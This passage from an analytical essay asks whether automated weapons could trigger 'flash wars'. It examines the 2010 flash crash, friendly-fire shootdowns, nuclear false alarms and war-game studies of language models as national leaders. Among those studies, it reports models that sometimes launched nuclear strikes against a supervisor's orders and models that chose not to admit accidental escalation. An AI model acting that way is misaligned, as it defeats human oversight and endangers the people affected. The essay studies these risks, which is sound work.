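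An older dispute supports him. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. The shield's software would have relied on assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of battle. Armed forces usually fix software errors in the field. Programmers flew to warships by helicopter, and people left debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. Parnas saw that a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such fixes.

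Some of Lindsay's doubts are out of date. He uses a list of conditions for successful automation, by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, that excludes tasks requiring long chains of reasoning. Newer systems handle these tasks far better. His point about judgement holds up better, because people still have to decide what the war is for, even with more capable machines.

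However, people can exercise judgement in advance. A cabinet can spend a week deciding that 70% is enough and have that threshold written into the software. Lindsay accepts that full automation may be feasible where the decision can be specified beforehand and there is enough data to recognise the situation. Shooting down missiles is the obvious military case, and returning fire at a swarm is not very different. A flash war requires only that two hostile governments automate a few such narrow tasks and that their systems react to each other. Unreliable software would not prevent one either. Parnas gave good reasons to expect an automated defence to fail in its first real battle, but a government might deploy it anyway, and its failure could start the escalation.

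### Travel, resupply and occupation

Military campaigns consist mostly of moving, waiting, repairing and resupplying. Suppose human decisions about when to fire take up a tenth of a 30-day campaign. Even if machines made all of those decisions instantly, the campaign would still last 27 days. A cargo ship travelling 10,000 km at 20 knots (37 km/h) takes about eleven days, however quickly a computer orders it to leave.

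Supplies also limit the pace of a war. *Ghost in the Machine*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, cites an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023. The essay uses this figure to show how heavily modern armies use machines, but replacing those losses would also take more than 300 new drones a day. An army that cannot replace its drones that quickly has to slow down, however fast each drone picks its target.

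An army also needs soldiers to hold the territory it wins. The essay's central claim is that when well-matched states fight for their survival, only large numbers of people can settle the war. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with about 150,000 troops. The Soviet Union used roughly four times as many in 1968 to put down a rebellion in Czechoslovakia, a country about a fifth of Ukraine's size. A swarm might destroy a town's garrison in minutes, but it can't run the town, and troops may have to stay for years.

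These limits slow a war that has already started, but do little to stop a short clash from starting one. In the strait, the frigate is on fire after two minutes, and the reinforcements arrive eleven days later. Nuclear missiles barely face these limits, since they need no resupply and can cross an ocean in half an hour.

Fast clashes may even make wars longer. Lindsay argues that fighting is partly a test of how much each side is willing to suffer, and a state that sends robots reveals very little about that. Its enemy may test it in other ways, by attacking civilians, spreading the war to places without robots or holding out. He sees some evidence of this in the response to American drone campaigns. *Ghost in the Machine* also predicts that wars fought with machines will be "easier to start, harder to finish".

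Both predictions are consistent with the sceptics' claim that fast weapons need not produce fast wars. A long war leaves time to negotiate, which a flash war would not. But in the strait scenario, the two governments would be negotiating after one side had lost a crew, and each would be convinced that the other had fired first.

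## What accidents, market crashes and false alarms show

The strait crisis is fictional, like most of the examples on both sides of this dispute. The real events that come up most often are the American stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, mistaken shootdowns by Patriot batteries in 2003 and by the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, and false alarms of nuclear attack in 1979, 1980 and 1983. The table gives short answers to four questions about each.

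| Case | Was speed the cause? | Did machines react to machines? | Could a person have stopped it? | Did the other side escalate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Partly, along with a bad selling rule | Yes | Probably, but an automatic pause did | There was no enemy |
| Patriot, 2003 | It made errors harder to catch | No | Yes, with better information | The victims were allies, one of whom fired back |
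| Vincennes, 1988 | It made errors harder to catch | No | Yes, since a person gave the order | No |
| Nuclear alarms, 1979 and 1980 | No | No | Yes, and people did | No, though Moscow complained in 1979 |
| Nuclear alarm, 1983 | No | No | Yes, and Petrov did | No |

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They concluded that the crash began when one large investor used a program to sell E-Minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The order was worth $4.1 billion, according to *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reproduces the official summary. Share indices were already down more than 4% that day.

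Each minute, the program was to sell 9% as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the minute before, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The rule makes sense if heavy trading always means plenty of buyers, but on 6 May much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. They absorbed the selling for nine minutes from 2:32 p.m., then sold aggressively for three. Trading volume rose, so the investor's program sold faster. For the last minute and a half, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves because too few other investors wanted to buy.

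A simplified calculation shows that the program needed other machines to start a spiral. Selling 100 extra contracts in one minute would raise that minute's volume by 100 and the program's own sales in the next minute by only 9. Its sales could keep growing only if each extra contract changed hands more than 11 times within the minute (1 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 11.1). Fast programs can trade that quickly, but people could hardly do so. Speed therefore mattered more here than with the two booksellers' pricing programs.

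By 2:45 the investor had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Investors reducing their holdings had together sold about 80,000, while those increasing theirs had bought about 50,000. The one investor's sales were larger than the 30,000 shortfall, which supports the regulators' decision to blame that investor. TraderPlanet quotes their finding that the main indices fell a further 5–6% within minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down nearly 1,000 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

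At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The investor's program kept selling until 2:51 as the market rose. It had contributed to the crash before the pause but did not restart it afterwards, even though its rule had not changed, which is good evidence that the crash depended on how the programs interacted. Five seconds is too short for much deliberation, so the pause probably helped more by interrupting the programs than by giving people time to think.

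The pause applied only to the futures. Buyers were also disappearing from the market in individual shares, where more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices far from their values moments earlier. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. The SEC worked with the exchanges on a rule to pause trading in any share whose price moved too far. An advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

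The selling rule contributed to the crash at least as much as speed did. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the regulators' warning that a large automated sale is especially dangerous if the program ignores prices. A person watching the order also had 13 minutes to cancel it before the exchange intervened.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down one British and one American fighter, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radar missile.

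Whether this was a good record depends on whether the mistakes are measured against encounters or engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and there were some 60 Patriot units, so the Board put the possible encounters with friendly aircraft in the millions. Two mistakes in millions of encounters is a very low error rate. But the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles, so two of their eleven engagements, or 18%, were against their own side. The US Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and calls it unacceptable. When there are more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very accurate system can end up with a large share of its engagements being against friendly aircraft.

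The Patriot operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, in which crews have little time to examine each target, but Iraq fired few missiles. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army blamed 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, during which officers lost some of the skills needed to track everything in the air.

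A person who wanted to check the software's classification had little to check it against. The Board wrote that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links even to its own headquarters. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Army went to war with a fault it already knew about, which counts against the sceptics' argument that armed forces will hold back from unreliable automation. Afterwards, though, its advisers recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Altmann and Sauer likewise list the danger of "high-tempo fratricide" among the reasons armed forces have to keep people involved.

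In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot took the battery for an enemy one and bombed its radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Nobody was hurt. This is the only military case here in which a machine's mistake drew fire. The pilot and the crew were on the same side, so neither had a reason to continue once they knew who the other was, but enemies might not stop after identifying each other.

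### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all of the roughly 290 people aboard. The encounter lasted 7 minutes and 8 seconds. Tapes from the cruiser's Aegis combat system let investigators compare what the system had recorded with what the crew believed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which is reported in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

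| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis | Events on the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Just after take-off | The crew label the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | A crewman reports a military identification code, and others conclude it is an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | About 7,000 ft | The captain tells his superior he will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
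| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Reports follow that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The ship launches two missiles |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 ft | The missiles hit |

The airliner never descended before the missiles hit, and it transmitted a civilian code throughout. Fogarty concluded that the military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The crewman had aimed his code reader at the airport and left it there for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. The device did not follow a selected aircraft automatically, so the error was partly a design fault.

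The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The crewman who made them had the correct altitude on his console, and so did the officer who passed them to the captain, but the ship's large screens did not show altitude. Medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously fits new information to what they already expect. The crew were also in a gun battle with Iranian boats, one of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had added to the tension. Several of them remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet, a height it passed through as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

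Speed made these errors harder to correct. Captain Will Rogers learned of the aircraft less than four minutes before he decided to fire, and General George Crist, the regional commander, estimated that Rogers really had under a minute to decide. Fogarty observed that naval weapons often "react more quickly than sensors can evaluate". Yet an officer on the Vincennes called out that the aircraft might be an airliner, and the captain of the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, judged it no threat based on its course, its lack of radar emissions and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. He had the same few minutes, although he could think more calmly because his ship was not in the gun battle.

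Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any one report would have changed the decision, because the aircraft was still approaching and not answering warnings.

Fogarty thought that Rogers might have held fire if he had relied only on the ship's computers. The case is therefore some evidence that people should pay closer attention to machines, but poor evidence that they must guard against them. Still, letting the ship's Aegis system decide might not have saved the airliner, because the crew had already entered it as an F-14, and the fully automatic mode fires at aircraft that the system has classed as hostile.

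The aftermath is more relevant to political decision time. The ship reported at 07:19 that it had shot down an F-14. By 14:45 the regional naval command knew that Flight 655 was overdue, but it still reported a "probable F-14". At 16:30, more than nine hours after the shootdown, the Vincennes still reported that an F-14 had been descending through 7,800 feet. Crowe told the public that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* explains that both claims were wrong. The correct data were on the ship's tapes the whole time. Iran complained to the United Nations and did not attack the American fleet, but if it had struck back that afternoon, Washington would have chosen its response based on a false account.

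### False alarms of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that the alarm was false, and that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was about to telephone Carter when the correction came. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 1981 that someone had accidentally fed test data into the live warning system.

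The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent a message complaining about the false alarm. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, hard-liners in Washington won approval for a reply that called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". A State Department adviser, Marshal Shulman, thought this wording "gratuitously insulting". The letters made relations a little worse, but officials had time to argue over them.

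Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the next alarms for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but bomber crews still ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's display showed submarine missiles too. The incident lasted about 30 minutes, according to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memo to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980). The component responsible had also caused a six-second false warning on 28 May.

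The fault was in a small circuit. NORAD constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The circuit had randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD reproduced the error on 6 June while looking for its source, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

The officers recognised the 3 June alarm as false because the satellites and radars had detected no missiles, the numbers made no sense as an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. They could check the alarm against sensor data because the sensors that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to each command post as well as through NORAD. The Patriot crews had no comparable second source, and the officers on the Vincennes had one but did not look at it. A person in the loop is much less useful if they see only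 the output of the machine that has failed.

People can also keep a mistaken response going. On 3 June the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because its take-off was part of a procedure already under way. A Soviet observer might have seen the aircraft leave with no way of knowing why. Strategic Air Command later changed its instructions so that under most conditions the duty officer would compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

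Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not been close to unleashing nuclear war. The figures give this some support. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about unusual sensor readings, or nearly seven a day, and another 147 about possible threats. Only four alarms went to the next level, and none reached the final one, which would have brought in the president. But the senators also asked whether officers busy tracing false data could have dealt with a real attack that followed.

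In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko showed an incoming American attack. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported it to his superiors as a malfunction. Horowitz writes that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. "Easily" is a guess, because Petrov could report an attack but could not order a response. His superiors would still have had to believe the warning and act on it. Horowitz also relies partly on a 2013 BBC article, whereas Hart and Goldwater wrote within months of the alarms they investigated and had access to the people and equipment involved.

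The time available determined whether people could check these alarms, though speed did not cause any of them. NORAD took eight minutes to check its alarm in 1979. A ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, so leaders would have had as little as two minutes left. Missiles that took six minutes would have arrived before NORAD had an answer.

### How far the market comparison holds

Scharre's comparison in Foreign Policy between flash crashes and a possible flash war is useful because the 2010 crash is the only one of these cases in which automated systems triggered one another's actions. The crash shows that programs that each follow their instructions can together produce a result nobody intended, and this mechanism is not specific to finance.

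The mechanisms that stopped the crash would be much harder to reproduce in war. Every E-Mini trade went through the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which could halt all trading at once without the traders' consent. No authority can halt the weapons of two hostile states in this way. Exchanges could also cancel trades afterwards, but nobody could undo the deaths of the passengers on Flight 655. Falling prices also attract bargain hunters, whose purchases push prices up again. Damage to a frigate gives both governments a reason to stop, but it also gives the government that owns the ship a reason to retaliate.

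In other respects the comparison exaggerates the danger. Trading programs trade in the same market every working day, while rival swarms can trigger each other only if governments place them close together and authorise them to fire. States can also restrain their own weapons without an agreement. Rogers held fire at 20 miles even though he had permission to shoot, and Strategic Air Command changed its alert instructions without asking Moscow to do the same. Such restraint is much harder for forces that would be destroyed if they waited, like the swarms over the strait.

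None of the military cases led to a larger war, but that is little reassurance, because the opponent never had automated weapons authorized to respond. Iranian and Soviet leaders had time to decide what to do, which leaders would not have in a flash war.

Even for nuclear false alarms, a few peaceful endings are weak evidence that the risk was low. If the alarms of November 1979, 3 June 1980, 6 June 1980 and 1983 had each had an independent one-in-five chance of leading to war, there would still have been a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that all four ended peacefully. Hart and Goldwater's reassurance is more convincing because they could explain how officers had caught the error. None of these cases includes an exchange between opposing autonomous weapons, so they cannot support even a rough estimate of how often such an exchange would escalate.

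## What war games and AI simulations show

Because real cases are scarce, researchers also study escalation with war games, in which players make decisions in a fictional crisis. The players used to be people, but in some recent games they are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

People often cite these games as evidence that machines make crises more dangerous. That could mean that machines choose more violent actions than people would, that they act faster, or that speed itself changes how a crisis ends. In the strait, a program that answered every shot with a heavier one would be aggressive even if it took an hour to reply, and one that fired back in a split second would not be aggressive if it never fired more heavily than the enemy. Most of the experiments are about aggression, and only one reports an effect of speed.

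### Fast machines with human players

The most direct war-game support for the fear of machine-speed war comes from a game RAND reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and RAND found that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation.

The players could also choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they used these settings to show resolve. A government that gives its swarm permission to fire shows its opponent that it is serious, because it has given up some control over what happens next. But it also removes the pause in which an officer might spot a mistake when tension is high. The signal may well work. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible because it leaves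 people with less control. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues had doubted that a state would gain much from this.

RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly signals of de-escalation. Laird gave a similar warning, but he co-wrote RAND's 2020 report, so the report is not independent support for his view.

RAND calls the report exploratory. A single game can show that speed might contribute to escalation, but not how often it would, or whether the same players would have kept the peace with slower weapons. To find that out, researchers would have to play the same crisis many times and change only the speed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made a similar complaint about the whole field in *Algorithmic Stability* (2023). It argues that claims about destabilizing AI rested on literature reviews, imagined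 scenarios and "illustrative wargames designed more for gaining perspective than for evaluating strategy".

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

RAND's game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than unmanned ones, possibly because killing a crew is more likely to provoke retaliation than destroying a drone. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this by giving different teams the same crisis and changing only whether the aircraft had a crew.

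He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on how to respond. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia has shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

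All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams proposed measures such as a diplomatic protest, a show of force, fighter escorts for later flights or a route further from the border. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, random assignment would put those three in the crewed games only once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg does not claim statistical significance for so few games, but he reports that a survey experiment with military officers supported the result.

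The discussions suggest why the teams differed. Six of the seven worried that retaliation might cause unwanted escalation, so the teams that chose strikes were mostly aware of the risk. But only the teams that had lost a crew wanted to weaken Katunia's forces, and two of them also wanted to punish it. Russia reacted in much the same way in 2015. It ignored Turkey's destruction of a Russian drone in October, but when Turkey shot down a crewed jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

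War games have no real casualties, and Lin-Greenberg admits that this may make players take more risks. This objection is weaker against his comparison than against most, because the stakes were equally unreal for both groups. The players were also soldiers giving advice, and a president might care more about public opinion. Because Katunia followed a script, nobody could see whether its response to a strike would have started a spiral of escalation.

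Lin-Greenberg's result supports Leys's view that crises between unmanned forces may be less dangerous, but only as long as people choose the response. The drones in the game were remotely piloted, and each team had half an hour to decide that losing one was not worth a war. Over the strait, the software returns fire before anyone can make that judgement. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if a state keeps losing drones, particularly if it has few of them.

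CSIS ran two games in early 2023, with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. They led a nuclear power in a crisis with a nuclear rival, whose scripted moves became steadily more violent. Only one randomly chosen group knew how much AI the rival used. The two groups did not differ significantly in how hard they responded at first or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But after the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, the players who did not know its AI capabilities hit back significantly harder.

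The CSIS experiment could not test whether AI is inherently escalatory, though CSIS takes the early results as evidence against that view. Both groups faced a rival with AI and differed only in what they knew about that AI. To measure the effect of AI itself, CSIS would have needed a group whose rival had none, and it suggests including one in future games. With only 29 players, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

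In their discussions, some players who knew the rival's capabilities considered attacking the systems that helped it make decisions, hoping to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. CSIS warns that blinding a rival this way could trigger an automated nuclear response if that rival has a system like the Soviet Perimeter.

### Language models as national leaders

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat, by having them lead invented countries. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and that another AI system generated the consequences. All five showed statistically significant escalation early on, and some of it was sudden and hard to predict.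 Still, they chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, and nuclear attacks were rare.

Those models are now several generations old. Fujimoto and Benz report that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in twelve later models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5. In Xu's simulations, models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this. Newer models have since replaced those twelve as well.

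A language model that escalates is not necessarily more aggressive than a person, who might have done the same. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared 107 national security experts with players simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues are more cautious in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), saying that the models "can be" more aggressive and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed. They also note that the game had no nuclear options.

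*Human vs. Machine* is the only one of these experiments to put people and models through the same crisis. The claim that machines are more aggressive than people therefore depends heavily on one scenario and on models available by 2024.

### What deadlines did in Payne's games

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The developers have since released newer versions of all three models.

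Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them for his analysis but showed the models only the descriptions. On his scale, nuclear signalling starts at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of strategic nuclear strikes at 850, while strategic nuclear war is 1,000.

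Nine games had no deadline and could run for up to 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a time limit.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's wins against the other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini's wins against the other models | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's wins against the other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's highest action in a game (median) | 175 | 900 |
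| GPT-5.2's games with tactical nuclear use or higher | 17% | 100% |
| Average length of a game | 21.6 turns | 11.1 turns |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly held back even when losing, but with one it could escalate suddenly at the end. In a game about regime survival, it announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but took only conventional action. On turn 19, the last, it chose a large campaign of nuclear strikes. Gemini had predicted an all-out conventional effort, based partly on GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it announced. Claude's median escalation level stayed at about 850 with or without a deadline.

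These deadlines were limits on the number of turns, not on thinking time. A model facing the last turn was under no more pressure to answer quickly than on the first. What changed was the value of waiting. In the earlier first-strike example, peace was worth 0, striking first −20 and being struck first −100, and a state would attack once it put the chance of an enemy attack above 20%. If it expects to lose territory when time runs out, continued peace might be worth only −15. The threshold then falls to

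(−15 − (−20)) / (−15 − (−100)) = 5 / 85 ≈ 6%.

The state has less reason to wait, even though it has as much time to think as before. Machine speed could similarly give a government less reason to wait if it expects to lose its forces within minutes, although Payne did not test that.

Payne also acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them. GPT-5.2's games with deadlines included a threat to the regime's survival and the fear of a first strike, either of which could encourage escalation even without a time limit. He thinks the deadlines were mainly responsible because each model behaved fairly consistently across scenarios. That is plausible, but he could have tested it by playing each scenario with and without a deadline.

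Payne also introduced accidents, in which the game, with a small probability, replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one. The opponent saw the new action without knowing that it was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86% of games. Gemini deliberately chose one of the three all-out nuclear wars. Accidents caused the other two, when the game raised GPT-5.2's chosen actions from scores of 725 and 950 to 1,000.

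Instead of trying to reassure their opponent after an accident, some models treated it as useful because it might make them look more willing to take risks. This danger differs from the one in the strait, where neither government knows what caused the first shot, because here one side knows but sees an advantage in not admitting it. The accidents in Payne's games could only increase violence, but a real malfunction may also stop a weapon from firing, so the games probably exaggerate how much accidents escalate a crisis.

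No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which they did in 6.9% of choices. Opponents reduced their level of violence after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks. If real advisory systems behaved like this, leaders would seldom see a compromise among their options. But Payne had no human players in the same games, so his results do not show how often people would have compromised.

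### The model or the rules of the game

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the rules of such games cause the violence. They had language models lead two nuclear powers through a border crisis and let the models set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The countries made demonstrations with nuclear weapons but avoided war, and they avoided it again when the analysts gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after the analysts gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

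League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which difference from Payne's games mattered. Payne's models had a menu of actions as well as goals. Some of his scenarios also told a player that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude repeated that line as a reason to press its advantage.

But the rules don't fully explain Payne's results. In his alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear strikes in a 16-turn game, while GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Both games used the same scenario and menu of actions, so the choice of model must also have mattered, unless the whole difference was due to chance.

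Even if explicit goals turned out to be the main cause, that would not be very reassuring. Armed forces give their weapons and staffs goals, and a government at war might ask for something close to "settle the dispute on our terms".

A third explanation is the models' training text. According to League and Dawson, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame text that contains a great deal about coercion and nuclear strategy and much less about backing down. Payne also mentions Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. League and Dawson saw a possible effect of training text in Napoleonic games, where the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened before. A model that repeats history this way can't be relied on to show how a new kind of crisis would unfold.

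The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, from August 2026, largely addresses the complaint about too few runs. Jensen, who also worked on the CSIS games, and his colleagues put single questions about nuclear policy to eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Newer models have since superseded most of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 answers in total.

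In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

That looks very different from Payne's results, in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Part of the gap arises because Payne's figure counts whole games rather than single answers. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with an independent 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use at least one in about 28% of games that long (1 − 0.98¹⁶). But GPT-5.2, the only model in both studies, used them in 64% of its games, so the difference in counting cannot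 explain the whole gap. An opponent that escalates, a contest with a winner and an approaching deadline probably account for much of the rest. This supports League and Dawson's suspicion about the rules, although it does not single out goals as the cause.

Jensen and colleagues also tested how wording affected the models' answers. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was in danger and a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but made no significant difference to the other five. Changing the country made a larger difference. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and the models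 may have taken them into account.

Asking the same question again often changed the answer. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Scharre worried that thousands of copies of the same software would all make the same mistake. Copies of these models could instead give two commanders opposite advice about the same crisis, which would make their behaviour hard for either side to predict. Because the answers vary so much, a few games like Payne's, most of them played under different conditions, cannot reliably separate a model's usual behaviour from chance.

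More runs do not show whether a model's usual behaviour is sensible or humanlike. League and Dawson point out that playing one model a thousand times measures its bias precisely without revealing that it is biased. Detecting the bias requires a comparison with something outside the model, and the benchmark has no human answers. People bring institutional knowledge, professional beliefs and attitudes to risk to a war game, according to an essay in War on the Rocks. Payne suspects that fear also matters, since models do not feel the horror of nuclear war that may have restrained human leaders.

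The benchmark's fixed options are another limit. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of the questions with "none of the above" added, the models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation. Most of the models' alternatives resembled one of the original options with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A real crisis would allow such combinations and the other side would respond to them, but a single question cannot include that response.

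### What a test of speed would need

None of the experiments with language models tested speed. They put the models in the role of leaders or their advisers, not of the software that fires a gun. Payne's models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning in 329 turns, or nearly 1,200 words for each player on each turn. Producing 1,200 words takes about 24 seconds at an assumed 50 words a second. The crew facing the faster missile in the earlier example had less than 11 seconds left once they had approved a shot. A ship would leave its defence against such a missile to a much simpler program, and these experiments provide almost no evidence about how such programs behave.

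An aggressive AI adviser could still make a crisis worse, particularly if officials are prone to automation bias, but that danger would exist even if the adviser were slow. Officials could also reject the advice, so a model's choice in a game is weak evidence of what a government would do.

League and Dawson propose running one crisis several hundred times with a single, unchanging model, varying only whether it has explicit goals and whether it chooses from a menu. This could show whether the rules of the game cause the escalation, but it would not test speed either. A test of speed could vary only the time between replies, using four seconds, a minute and an hour, and keep the forces, goals and rules the same. Simple programs would control each side's drones under fixed rules of engagement, and human players would receive reports and could order a halt.

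They would also have to repeat each version with replies that grow stronger and with replies that grow weaker. According to the calculation for the strait, speed makes the fighting worse only when replies grow stronger. If the human players escalated as often after slow exchanges as after fast ones, speed would matter less than Altmann and Sauer fear. If fast exchanges regularly did so much damage that the players no longer wanted to order a halt, that would be much stronger evidence for a flash war than RAND's single game.

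## Human control and the pace of targeting in recent wars

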